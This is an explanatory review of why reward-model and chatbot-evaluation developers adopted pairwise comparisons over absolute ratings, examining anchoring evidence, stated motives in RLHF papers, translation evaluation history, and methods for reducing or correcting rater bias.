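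Zhao and colleagues also had experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compare pairs of the same paintings after two days' rest. While rating, the experts could look at reference paintings that showed what each score meant. The experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and some experts gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items while others did so for 81%. Part of this spread may reflect differences between the paintings, since the experts worked in three groups that each judged a different kind.

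Agreement between experts was 0.31 for the ratings converted into pairs and 0.37 for the direct comparisons, measured by Fleiss' kappa (as with alpha, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The conversion keeps only each expert's own ordering, so differences in leniency can't explain the gap, but ties on the five-point scale, noise or anchoring could. The experts also made their comparisons last, when they already knew the paintings, which may have increased their agreement.

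The comparisons in this study took about 108 hours of expert time, while all the ratings took about 7, because 50 paintings need only 50 ratings per quality but the researchers collected 612 comparisons. The ranking from a single expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts in the group, compared with 0.79 for a single expert's ratings. The same budget could have paid for many more raters instead.

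The other recent evidence is more limited. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that eight people were faster on average at comparing image captions than at rating them, and agreed more when comparing. The researchers also trained one model on ratings and another on comparisons, and the two ranked captions almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.812 and 0.804. However, the training data came from a dataset of ratings, so the comparisons were probably converted from those ratings and can't show what comparisons made by people would have added.

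Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) released a dataset with *Artificial Hivemind* that may already allow a better test with chatbots. It contains 31,250 human judgements of chatbot answers, including both absolute ratings and pairwise preferences, with 25 people judging each example. Researchers could split those 25 people into two groups to measure how often people disagree within one format, a baseline that Bansal and colleagues could only approximate, and then check whether people disagree more across formats.

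### Why matched studies mostly miss anchoring

Anchoring experiments have found that the largest kind of shift moves a whole run of scores together. Converting ratings into pairs removes this shift, so a study that collects both ratings and comparisons of the same items records no error, although a reward model trained on the raw scores would learn the shift. RewardBench also misses it, because it checks only which of two answers gets the higher score.

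The lower error and higher agreement of comparisons are therefore mainly evidence about noise, ties and coarse scales. They are good reasons to use comparisons whether or not raters anchor. The results closest to anchoring are the side-by-side scores from Bansal and colleagues, the lean towards the second answer and the two scores for GPT-4's translations. All three concern how one item in a pair influences judgements of the other, a problem that comparisons can introduce.

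None of these studies deliberately varied what people had seen beforehand. An experiment could test both formats by first showing one group excellent answers and another group poor ones. Some people in each group would then score two middling answers, A and B, and the rest would choose between them. Suppose the scores for both are a point lower after the excellent answers. If 70% of people prefer A in both groups, comparisons have removed the anchor's effect. If 70% prefer A after the poor answers but 55% do after the excellent ones, the anchor has changed how good A seems relative to B, and comparisons have not removed that effect. Detecting a difference of that size would take only about 160 choices in each group.

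## Why developers said they chose comparisons

Comparisons have advantages unrelated to anchoring, such as fewer ties and less noise, so their popularity doesn't show that developers worried about anchors. Some of the papers that established the use of comparisons briefly explain the choice, often in a single sentence or a footnote. These explanations may be incomplete, but they show which problems the researchers thought worth mentioning.

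### Consistent scores were hard to get

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. This was especially true for simulated robots and for behaviours with no built-in score, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer each query. A score out of 10 would have been awkward because someone watching a robot wobble in the first few minutes can't know how well it will move an hour later.

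Christiano and colleagues do not specify what they mean by "consistent." One person may have scored the same clip differently on different occasions, two people may have used the scale differently, or everyone's scores may have shifted as the robots improved. Anchoring could contribute to the first problem and would directly cause the last, but they do not single it out.

Their model of human error gives a hint about what they had in mind. It assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however different the two clips are:

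P(person prefers clip A) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

Even when one clip is vastly better, the model gives only a 95% probability that a person will choose it. The formula does not depend on which clips the person saw earlier. Human feedback on Atari games worked less well than simulated feedback, and the researchers suggested labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace as possible causes.

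They also cite MacGlashan and colleagues' paper on the virtual dog, whose trainers scored the same step differently depending on the dog's earlier behavior. Their stated objection to that line of work is that the learner improves only while a person is giving feedback, which seems infeasible for a game that takes thousands of hours to learn. If context-dependent scores had been an important reason for using comparisons, this would have been a natural place to mention them.

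Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons using a program with access to each clip's true reward in place of human raters. In one version, the program reported which clip had the higher total reward. In the other, it reported the totals themselves, and the reward model learned to predict them by minimizing squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Leniency and memory of the previous clip couldn't affect the program's ratings, so human bias can't explain the result.

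The researchers' likely explanation is that the rewards varied greatly in size. Suppose two clips of a fallen robot have totals of 1 and 2, and two clips of a running robot have totals of 100 and 120. A reward model that predicts 110 for both running clips has a squared error of 200. A model that gets the running clips right but swaps the two fallen ones has a squared error of only 2, so training does little to correct the swap. With comparisons, the loss is 0.69 for the tie and 1.31 for the swap, so training penalizes the swap more.

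In the Atari games, the researchers clipped the rewards so that the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive, negative or zero. This removed the problem of scale, and neither format was consistently better. A rating from 1 to 7 also has a narrow range, so the robot result is weak evidence about ratings of chatbot answers.

### From robots to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They explain in a footnote that people in early experiments struggled to make consistent, fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Experiments on synthetic tasks had also shown that comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores. The word "almost" suggests that the researchers would have been content with scores if people could have given reliable ones.

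This reason concerns precision more than anchoring. A rater may easily tell a 3 from a 6 but not know whether a summary deserves 6.2 or 6.4. The rater would have that difficulty even with the first summary in a session, before seeing anything that could act as an anchor.

People may find it easier to choose between texts than to score them, but the labellers did not agree very well on comparisons either. They chose the best of four texts, so random choices would have matched 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, but they agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on the positivity of a text and 46% on summaries.

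Ziegler and colleagues give a separate reason for offering four texts instead of two. The labeller has to read the original passage only once, so each extra text takes less time. This reason supports offering more texts at once, but it would apply equally if the labeller scored all four.

Later papers from Anthropic discuss the choice less. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) say they use pairs "for simplicity". They wanted to train models on data with many levels of quality, such as summaries, and on data with only two, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Turning everything into pairs let them use one training method. They also found that learning from ranked examples worked much better than imitating good examples, but this result supports using bad examples in training, which ratings can also supply.

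In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had people talk with a model and pick the better of two replies at each step. They note that the developers of LaMDA, Google's chatbot, had collected absolute ratings instead, but they don't argue for either format. Comparisons were therefore not yet universal in 2022.

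Anchoring could have seriously harmed Bai and colleagues' project. They updated their models about once a week, so the crowdworkers saw steadily better replies, which can raise raters' standards. Comparisons offer some protection against this, but it would be a mistake to assume the developers chose them for that reason without a statement from them.

### The paper that mentions anchoring

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) criticize the usual test of chatbots, in which a person chats with a bot and then rates it, usually from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. They cite "strong anchoring effects", meaning that the first systems people evaluate affect their later ratings. A bot that scores 3.4 in one paper may therefore be no better than one that scores 3.1 in another, if the second paper's raters started with better bots.

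Li and colleagues objected to rating scales mainly because of the expense. Scores from different papers weren't comparable, so anyone with a new bot had to pay people to rate the older bots again. They proposed saving each bot's conversations and showing people conversations from two bots side by side. A researcher could then compare a new bot directly with conversations from an earlier paper.

Anchoring was one of several complaints the researchers had about ratings, and they treated it as a known problem without measuring its size. Annotators also differed in how generous they were and in how widely they spread their scores. The ratings were often too insensitive to show a statistically significant difference between bots, and collecting them was slow and costly.

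Their procedure also changed more than the format. Each worker judged only a few pairs, and no pair of conversations appeared twice. Workers had to pass a check in which one speaker was clearly better, and the researchers tested 13 ways of wording the question. A worker who judges so few pairs has little chance to anchor on earlier ones, so even a large improvement in reliability would not have shown that comparisons were the cause.

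The method spread quickly. The following year, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used it as the main evaluation and described it as having advantages over both ratings of whole conversations and comparisons of single replies.

In a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) cite ACUTE-EVAL as recent work that supports their decision to collect comparisons instead of Likert scores. This is the closest that any of the main early papers on reward modelling comes to giving anchoring as a reason for choosing comparisons. They don't specify in the footnote which of the complaints about ratings persuaded them.

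The timing also makes it unlikely that the complaint about anchoring changed their minds. Several members of the team, including Stiennon, had already collected comparisons for the 2019 project. ACUTE-EVAL appeared in the same month as the paper on that project, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had worked on the 2017 experiments. The footnote seems more like support for an existing practice than the reason the team adopted it.

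Amodei is an author of both Anthropic papers and of the three earlier papers on training from comparisons. Researchers often keep using a method that has worked for them, so the use of the same format in all five papers is weaker evidence than if five independent teams had chosen it.

### Where the same teams kept scores

Some of these researchers still used ratings for evaluation, which suggests they saw some value in them. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. They wanted to know how their summaries were better, and a single choice between two summaries can't show whether the preferred one was more accurate or just easier to read.

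Another reason the researchers used ratings for news articles was that their model's summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, which made them hard to compare directly. Ratings let the researchers plot quality against length and compare summaries of similar length.

The instructions described what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant and included several summaries that the researchers had already scored. A summary that contained anything absent from the original post could score no more than 5 for accuracy. A rule like this leaves less room for the previous summary to influence the score, although the scored examples could also act as anchors.

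In this project, the best model's summaries received a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, and the ratings couldn't be used to rank those summaries against each other. This is a good reason to train on comparisons, and it doesn't depend on the order in which people read the summaries.

The comparisons also used a scale. Labellers gave their choice on nine points, according to how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers set a separate threshold for each labeller, above which that person's choices should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time. They evidently expected people to use the nine points differently, and used the thresholds to select clearer examples for testing the reward model.

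Stiennon and colleagues worried that labellers' judgements might change over time, which they call "labeler drift". Most batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people. If labellers had begun to choose the human summaries more often, that would probably have meant their criteria had changed, but how often they chose them stayed roughly constant.

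This check can detect a change in what labellers value, such as a growing taste for longer summaries, but not a general rise in their standards. Such a rise could have affected the ratings from 1 to 7, but it cancels out when labellers compare two summaries.

OpenAI used comparisons again in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Labellers ranked four to nine outputs from several models at a time, which sped up the collection of comparisons for the reward model. They also rated answers from 1 to 7 as part of the evaluation.

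Anthropic relied more heavily on comparisons for evaluation. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 head-to-head judgements and converted them into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. They randomised which model appeared on which side of the screen. Yet people barely distinguished the largest model from one a quarter of its size. The researchers did not believe the two were equally capable, and attributed the result to the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. Comparisons don't guarantee fine distinctions if raters can't see the differences or don't look for long enough.

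### Machine translation went back to scores

Machine translation researchers adopted comparisons earlier and later abandoned them as their main method. Their best-known evaluation is an annual competition called WMT, in which people judge translations from many systems. In its first years, annotators rated each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it preserved.

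In 2007 the organisers tried ranking alongside these ratings. Annotators agreed with one another more often and worked faster when they ranked translations. The organisers also thought annotators had trouble applying the five-point scales. Some made up their own rules for what each number meant, while others used the numbers to rank the translations instead of judging each against a fixed standard. Using the numbers to rank resembles a range effect, though the organisers' broader concern was that the scales were unclear. They dropped the five-point ratings the next year, and annotators then usually ranked five translations at a time.

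Ranking showed that one translation was better than another but not whether either was good, so it couldn't measure progress from one year to the next. A system's share of wins also depended partly on which other systems it was compared with. The number of possible pairs grew much faster than the number of systems.

The organisers tested a new kind of rating in 2016 and made it their main method in 2017. Mathur and colleagues analysed this kind of rating, which uses a 100-point slider, hidden checks for careless workers and a correction for leniency. The two methods had ranked the 2016 systems very similarly, and the new one also indicated how good each system was.

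Mathur and colleagues found a small pull towards the previous score. This mattered little for WMT, which needed only an average for each system. It could matter more in training data for a reward model, because developers often have only one judgement of each answer.

WMT has since changed its methods again. As translation systems improved, crowdworkers' ratings became less reliable at separating the best ones, and researchers turned to experienced annotators who mark individual errors. In the competition's main method by 2024, annotators still gave each translation an absolute score from 0 to 100, but they marked its errors first.

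This history is evidence against the idea that absolute scores are too inconsistent to use. The 2007 organisers rejected one five-point scale with vague instructions, and ten years later their successors went back to scores, with better quality control. Developers of reward models might have been able to do the same, but comparisons already worked well enough that they had little reason to try.

### Leaderboards and reward models in 2026

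Public leaderboards for chatbots and image generators now rely mostly on comparisons. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how sites such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turn visitors' votes into Elo scores. Comparisons suit these sites for reasons unrelated to anchoring. Visitors ask their own questions and may vote only once or twice, so one person's 4 for a poem would be almost impossible to compare with another's 5 for a tax calculation.

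*GenArena* is another example of later researchers explaining the move to comparisons. The paper tests language models as judges of images. Their rankings of image-editing systems correlate with LMArena's at 0.86 when they compare images, but at only 0.36 when they score each one. The paper attributes the unstable scores to the difficulty of keeping a consistent absolute standard, and cites 1998 work by Ariely. This may be a reasonable account of human judges, but it isn't evidence of what developers were thinking in 2017. It also has little to do with anchoring on earlier items, because the automated judges gave inconsistent scores to the same image in separate runs.

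The usual reward model learns from pairs of answers but gives each answer its own score. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the choice of training method depends largely on the data available. Developers use the Bradley-Terry loss for preferences, squared error for ratings, and a third method for answers labelled as right or wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss requires no absolute scores, so comparisons are convenient to train on, whatever the reason for collecting them.

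Developers who use a reward model now have a reason to prefer scores, because scoring takes less computation than comparing every pair. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgements, while scoring each answer takes 16. With 64 answers, the figures are 2,016 and 64. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that pairwise evaluation of many answers takes a lot of computation, particularly when the reward model writes out its reasoning before each judgement. Their model reads a whole group of answers at once, then scores and ranks them together.

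In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used both scores and comparisons to train a reward model for images. They first trained it on scores for about 48,000 generated or edited images, then refined it with about 4,000 pairs, because two images can deserve similar scores even when one is clearly preferable. The finished model still scores one image at a time.

They found that a training method based on Bradley-Terry pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale. Under this method, the reward for each pair rises with the gap between the two scores:

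reward = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(gap − *m*)/τ</sup>)

Here *m* is the gap the developers want and τ controls how quickly the reward rises. With *m* at 0 and τ at 1, the reward is 0.73 for a gap of 1 point, 0.95 for a gap of 3 and 0.99 for a gap of 5. The model can always increase its reward slightly by exaggerating the difference, even when the images are already in the right order. The researchers replaced this reward with one that stops rising once a score is far enough from the average score of the other image. Training on comparisons had damaged the absolute scores they wanted the model to produce.

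Such a model can inherit anchoring from people even though its final stage uses pairs. In *Think Before You Score*, experts corrected first-stage scores that another model had proposed, so they saw a number before settling on their own. The researchers later formed the pairs by ranking images according to their own model's scores. A bias in the experts' scores could therefore have affected which image counted as the better one. Using "preference pairs" doesn't necessarily mean that a person compared the two items.

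### How far anchoring was a motive

Most of the reasons that researchers gave would apply even if no rater had ever anchored.

| Stated reason | Who gave it | Does it depend on anchoring? |
|---|---|---|
| People compare more consistently than they score | Christiano and colleagues | Possibly in part |
| People struggle to make fine distinctions with numbers | Ziegler and colleagues | Possibly in part |
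| Annotators use the scale differently | Li and colleagues | No |
| The first systems people see affect later ratings | Li and colleagues | Yes |
| Ratings are slow, costly and often miss real differences | Li and colleagues | Only partly, through the cost of rating old systems again |
| Pairs make training simpler | Askell and colleagues | No |

These documents are evidence that anchoring was one reason developers used comparisons to evaluate chatbots. The evidence for reward models is much weaker. It consists of a footnote in a paper with several complaints about ratings, written by a team whose members had already been using comparisons. None of the reasons published by developers of reward models support the stronger claim that they abandoned ratings mainly because of anchoring.

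Anchoring may have mattered more than the developers realised. Raters who give the same summary a 4 after good ones and a 5 after bad ones will look inconsistent to a researcher who doesn't check the order, and both of the earliest papers seem to describe inconsistent ratings. OpenAI's early experiments with absolute scores for text could help settle the question if anyone recorded the order of the scores, but the published footnote gives only the conclusion.

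## Tests of ways to reduce anchoring in ratings

Comparisons can't replace ratings everywhere, because they don't show whether both answers are bad, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Audio researchers face the second problem in MUSHRA, a standard listening test in which people hear several versions of a recording side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, note that the official guidance allows at most 12 versions, and find that five or six is best for online listeners, who tire easily. Tests in which people rate one version at a time can include any number of versions.

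Scores are also easy to reuse. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people score whole clips of a robot from 0 to 10, then paired the scores to train a reward model. A comparison gives one pair, but each new score can be paired with every earlier one, so 300 scores give 44,850 pairs. However, one shifted score affects 299 of those pairs.

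### A separate order for each rater

The cheapest remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each rater, so that raters no longer share the same shifts. In the translation ratings that Mathur and colleagues analysed, scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring item than after a low-scoring one, or about 0.09 either side of the middle. If 15 raters each have their own random order, the shift raises an item's score for some and lowers it for others. The typical shift in the item's average is then

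0.09 / √15 ≈ 0.023

If all 15 share one order, the average is off by the full 0.09.

Shuffling helps much less when items have few ratings. The typical shift is 0.052 with three raters and still 0.09 with one. A reward model trained on single ratings benefits from shuffling only because the shifts no longer depend on the answers' content.

Researchers often shuffle items without measuring what it achieves. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students rate 150 items on three different scales. They shuffled the items "to reduce anchoring and fatigue effects", but had no unshuffled group for comparison. That is forgivable, since shuffling takes almost no effort when raters can see the items in any order, as they can with chatbot answers but not with figure-skating performances.

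### Choosing the first items

When items are shown in random order, the first ones each rater sees are still arbitrary. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) tested whether a better choice of first items would help. They ran 17 experiments with 1,640 online annotators, who read customer reviews one at a time and scored how positive each writer was, from 1 to 5. Annotators could not go back and change a score.

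Annotators who began with the most positive food reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with the most negative gave higher ones. The same contrast effect appeared with circles and synthetic speech. Annotators with no special opening made errors about 19% larger on their first five reviews than on their last five, even though each annotator saw the reviews in a separate random order.

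The remedy was to add three reviews at the start and ignore their scores. To choose them, the researchers trained a simple model to predict from an annotator's first three reviews whether the annotator's later error would be high or low. They then turned the model's most useful features into rules. The first review should be neither very positive nor very negative, the second should be very negative, and the third should deserve about a 3. The second and third should also be reviews that earlier annotators agreed on fairly well.

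| Reviews to score | Error with no opening set | Error with a random opening set | Error with the chosen opening set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, first set | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | – | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | – | 0.16 |

Error here is the average distance, in points, between an annotator's score and the average score from a separate large group. Annotators had to give whole numbers, while the group's average could be a fraction such as 3.4, so an error of at least 0.19 to 0.25 was unavoidable. The figures seem to leave out this minimum, and the hotel figures can't include it because they are below it. With the minimum added back, the chosen reviews reduced total error by about 11% to 14%, not the 19% to 24% the paper reports.

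Only the first food set included a group that started with random reviews. In that set, three extra reviews of any kind accounted for 0.04 of the 0.11 improvement, and choosing them well accounted for the rest. On the other two sets, practice alone might explain much of the gain. Toker and colleagues also added annotators to some experiments until the differences were significant, which tends to exaggerate effects. The differences are too clear to be entirely due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

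A fixed opening can also give every annotator the same anchor. Suppose annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 and no overall bias, and a fixed opening reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 but raises everyone's scores by 0.2. The average error of one annotator falls from 0.56 to 0.51, but the typical error in the mean of 15 annotators rises from 0.18 to 0.25, because averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared one. A fixed opening is therefore more likely to help a project that collects one rating per answer than one that averages many.

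The three extra items add proportionally less work in longer sessions, making up about 17% of a batch of 18 but 3% of a batch of 103. Nobody tested whether the benefit lasts through a longer session.

### Undoing a moving scale

Developers can try to correct ratings they have already collected. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* models a rater who learns the scale during the session and gives the item in position *t* a score of *r*/(*t* + 1), where *r* is the item's rank among those seen so far. For each item in turn, the paper's algorithm multiplies the score by *t* + 1 to recover *r*, rounds the result to the nearest possible rank and inserts the item at that place in a running list.

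| Position | Item | Score | Recovered rank | List so far, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worst | 1/2 | 1 | Worst |
| 2 | Second best | 2/3 | 2 | Worst, second best |
| 3 | Best | 3/4 | 3 | Worst, second best, best |
| 4 | Second worst | 2/5 | 2 | Worst, second worst, second best, best |

The algorithm puts all four in the right order, which the raw scores do not.

Real raters start with some idea of what good and bad items look like, so the method treats the rater as having already seen *n*<sub>0</sub> other items and multiplies each score by *n*<sub>0</sub> + *t* + 1 instead. A large *n*<sub>0</sub> represents an experienced rater and results in little correction.

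Wang and Pananjady tried the method on their workers' scores for circles. When workers had seen five circles in every possible order, the raw scores ranked the circles well and the method over-corrected, especially with a small *n*<sub>0</sub>. It did better on the lopsided sequences. For the workers who finished on five large circles, it beat the raw scores with *n*<sub>0</sub> set to 5 or 10, but made large errors with *n*<sub>0</sub> set to 0.

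The correction helps when the order is bad and the setting is right, so a developer has to know both. Wang and Pananjady suggest finding *n*<sub>0</sub> from tasks with a known answer, or by adjusting it until two raters who saw the same sequence agree. The second approach seems risky, because two raters can agree while sharing the same bias. The correction also ignores any pull towards the previous score. Wang and Pananjady recommend it only as an extra tool, for instance to flag a candidate whose corrected rank and raw score disagree.

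### Correcting for the rater

Other corrections deal with differences between raters. They are more common, and people sometimes expect them to remove anchoring as well.

In *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, Akrami and Gamper (2022) estimated each listener's leniency by comparing their ratings with other people's ratings of the same recordings. If a listener gives 4, 5 and 5 to recordings that others rate 3.5, 4.2 and 4.3 on average, the listener rates about 0.67 points too high, and the correction subtracts that amount from each of their scores. A second version fitted a straight line for each listener to account for people who use only part of the scale.

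They tested both versions on 29,294 recordings with at least ten ratings each. They used four other listeners to estimate the correction and at least five more to check it. Most listeners' scores moved closer to the second group's average. This test favours the straight-line version, because fitting a line to noisy ratings pulls them towards the middle, which reduces error even if the listener is no better at telling recordings apart. The researchers call the results preliminary.

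Such corrections can also do harm. Wang and Shah give the example of John Langford, who normalised reviewers' scores for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012. Langford explained that the batches of papers assigned to different reviewers varied in quality much more than the reviewers varied in generosity. In that case, subtracting a reviewer's average mostly lowers the scores of papers because their batch was good, not because the reviewer was generous.

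Suppose the quality of papers has a standard deviation of 0.9 points and the leniency of reviewers has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average quality of six randomly chosen papers then has a standard deviation of 0.9/√6, or 0.37. Ignoring noise, subtracting each reviewer's average removes an error of 0.3 and introduces one of 0.37. The two errors are equal at nine papers. If a rater scores 400 randomly assigned answers, the introduced error is only about 0.045. Langford's experience is therefore a serious warning for projects in which each person rates a handful of items or chooses which ones to rate, but it matters less for large projects with random assignment. Comparing raters on the same items, as Akrami and Gamper did, also avoids most of the problem.

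Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate quality and severity together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used this version:

log(*P*<sub>k</sub> / *P*<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − ρ − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the log of the odds that a rater gives a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1. On the right, θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (such as accuracy), ρ is the rater's severity, and τ<sub>k</sub> is how reluctant that rater is to use score *k*. A rater whose severity is 1 higher than another's has 2.7 times lower odds of giving a 6 instead of a 5, other things being equal.

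They applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 raters gave to news summaries from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Among the AI systems, one called T5 had the highest average raw rating. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of it.

It isn't clear that the new ranking is better, because there was no independent measure of quality to check it against. Most raters had scored the summaries from all 19 sources for each article they read, so a severe rater lowered every source's average by about the same amount, and correcting for severity should hardly have changed the order. The change may come from how the model treats raters' uneven use of the scale, or from fitting a separate model for each source, which makes the sources' results harder to compare.

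Rasch models also require overlap in the answers that raters score. If one group of raters scores one set of answers and another group scores a different set, the model can't separate the raters' severity from the quality of the answers.

The assumption in these models that matters most for anchoring is that each rater is consistent. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) explains that two raters of different severity should disagree about the same comment, but each should apply the questions consistently. A rater who becomes stricter after a run of excellent answers violates this assumption. The standard model has no term for the preceding answers, so the shift ends up in the estimate of quality or in the noise.

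Researchers can add such a term by estimating severity separately for each condition. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with nine AI models that answered ten questions about each online comment in a set, from how respectful it was to whether it called for genocide. They placed the models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. (AI raters aren't always more severe than people. In *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of essay marking, a model was about as severe as the human expert.) When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine became significantly stricter. The same method would work on people. A dataset owner could estimate each rater's severity separately for answers that followed good ones and answers that followed bad ones, then compare the two.

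### Reference items on the screen

Reference items give raters a fixed point of comparison. When people scored a new robot clip for Liu and colleagues, the screen showed four clips they had already scored, along with the scores. The reward model predicted that two of these were about as good as the new clip, and the other two showed the robot moving in a similar way. People could revise the old scores or skip a clip they found hard to judge.

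Letting raters revise earlier scores is a sensible way to handle a rising standard. A rater who now thinks last week's 7 deserves a 5 can change it, so the dataset doesn't mix two scales. But the display can reveal roughly what the reward model predicts, without the rater knowing it. If the model predicts a 6 for a clip, the screen will tend to show two clips with scores near 6.

A handful of people tried the screen, and about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. Nobody used a version without the examples, so the experiment can't show whether the examples reduced or increased anchoring.

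MUSHRA listening tests include a clean original recording and at least one deliberately poor version, which audio researchers call the "anchor". Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier study that kept the poor versions the same and changed the other sounds. Scores still depended on whether the other sounds were mostly good or mostly bad.

Lechler and Balić therefore had listeners rate one system at a time beside the original and the poor version, so other systems in the study can't influence the score unless the listener has heard them elsewhere. In the first two experiments, the results were within 3.4 points and 0.5 points of ordinary MUSHRA scores. That agreement is good, but ordinary MUSHRA has range effects of its own, and no experiment varied the other systems to measure how much the new design helped.

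The references themselves affected the ratings. When the researchers replaced the poor version with a better one, the scores of the speech-compression systems fell, and two of the systems swapped ranks. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) reports a different pattern for synthetic speech. A very good extra reference seemed to lower the ratings of the other systems, while a poor one had no apparent effect, and the paper suggests leaving such references out. The two studies used different kinds of sound, so both may be right. Either way, a developer who changes the reference items halfway through a project can expect the scores to change.

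Reference items are more useful if they stay the same for months, because they can reveal a change in raters' standards. Suppose raters in January give a weak reference answer an average of 3 and a strong one an average of 6, and raters in June give the same two answers 2 and 5. A developer can put June's scores on January's scale:

corrected score = 3 + (June score − 2) × (6 − 3) / (5 − 2)

A June answer rated 4 becomes a 5. Unlike subtracting each month's average, this rescaling keeps any real improvement in the answers. Lechler and Balić recommend the same kind of rescaling for long-term monitoring. It works best with several unmarked reference answers mixed in with the others, since the listeners in *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* rated sounds lower when they knew those sounds were anchors.

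### Hiding the model's score

When the anchor is a model's score, developers can hide it until the person has given their own, so that the first human score can't depend on it. In the sitcom experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, people who saw a low prediction gave lower ratings than a control group that saw none. This tests only part of the procedure, in which people give a score, see the model's and may then revise their own. Patel and colleagues followed the full procedure with business school answers, but had no group that saw the automated scores from the start.

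In comments published by ICML, one respondent argued for the same rule in scientific reviewing, wanting reviewers to score papers before reading one another's reviews. The respondent recalled a very famous reviewer calling a paper terrible, after which the only person who had liked it gave way. But the respondent also thought the famous reviewer had made valid points. Revised scores are hard to judge because they reflect both deference and learning.

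Keeping both scores gets around much of this. The first can check the model, and the second may be the better estimate of quality.

Hiding the model's output slows people down, since its suggestions can save them time. One compromise is to hide the output for a random tenth of the items and measure the model's accuracy only on those.

### Checks for a dataset owner

A project that records the order of the items, and any number on the screen, can measure its own anchoring fairly cheaply.

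One way to check for anchoring is to show a rater some items twice, once after a good item and once after a bad one, in random order. The difference between the two scores includes noise, so a single repeat is weak evidence. If repeated scores typically differ by 0.8 standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.18 requires about 155 repeats. The two showings should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first score.

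Another way to reduce anchoring is to give different raters the same items in different orders. When Wang and Pananjady swapped the first and last circles in a sequence, the number of workers who scored those two in the right order went from 10 out of 50 to 49 out of 50. A researcher who had used only one order would have concluded either that nearly all the workers could rank the two circles correctly or that most could not.

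If the screen shows a reference score or a model's judgement, the owner can test its effect by hiding it from a random group of raters. Suppose people agree with a model's label 85% of the time when they see it and 70% when they don't. About 120 labels in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Randomly changing the displayed number for a third group would also show how far ratings move for each point added. The owner should tell raters afterwards that some of the numbers were altered.
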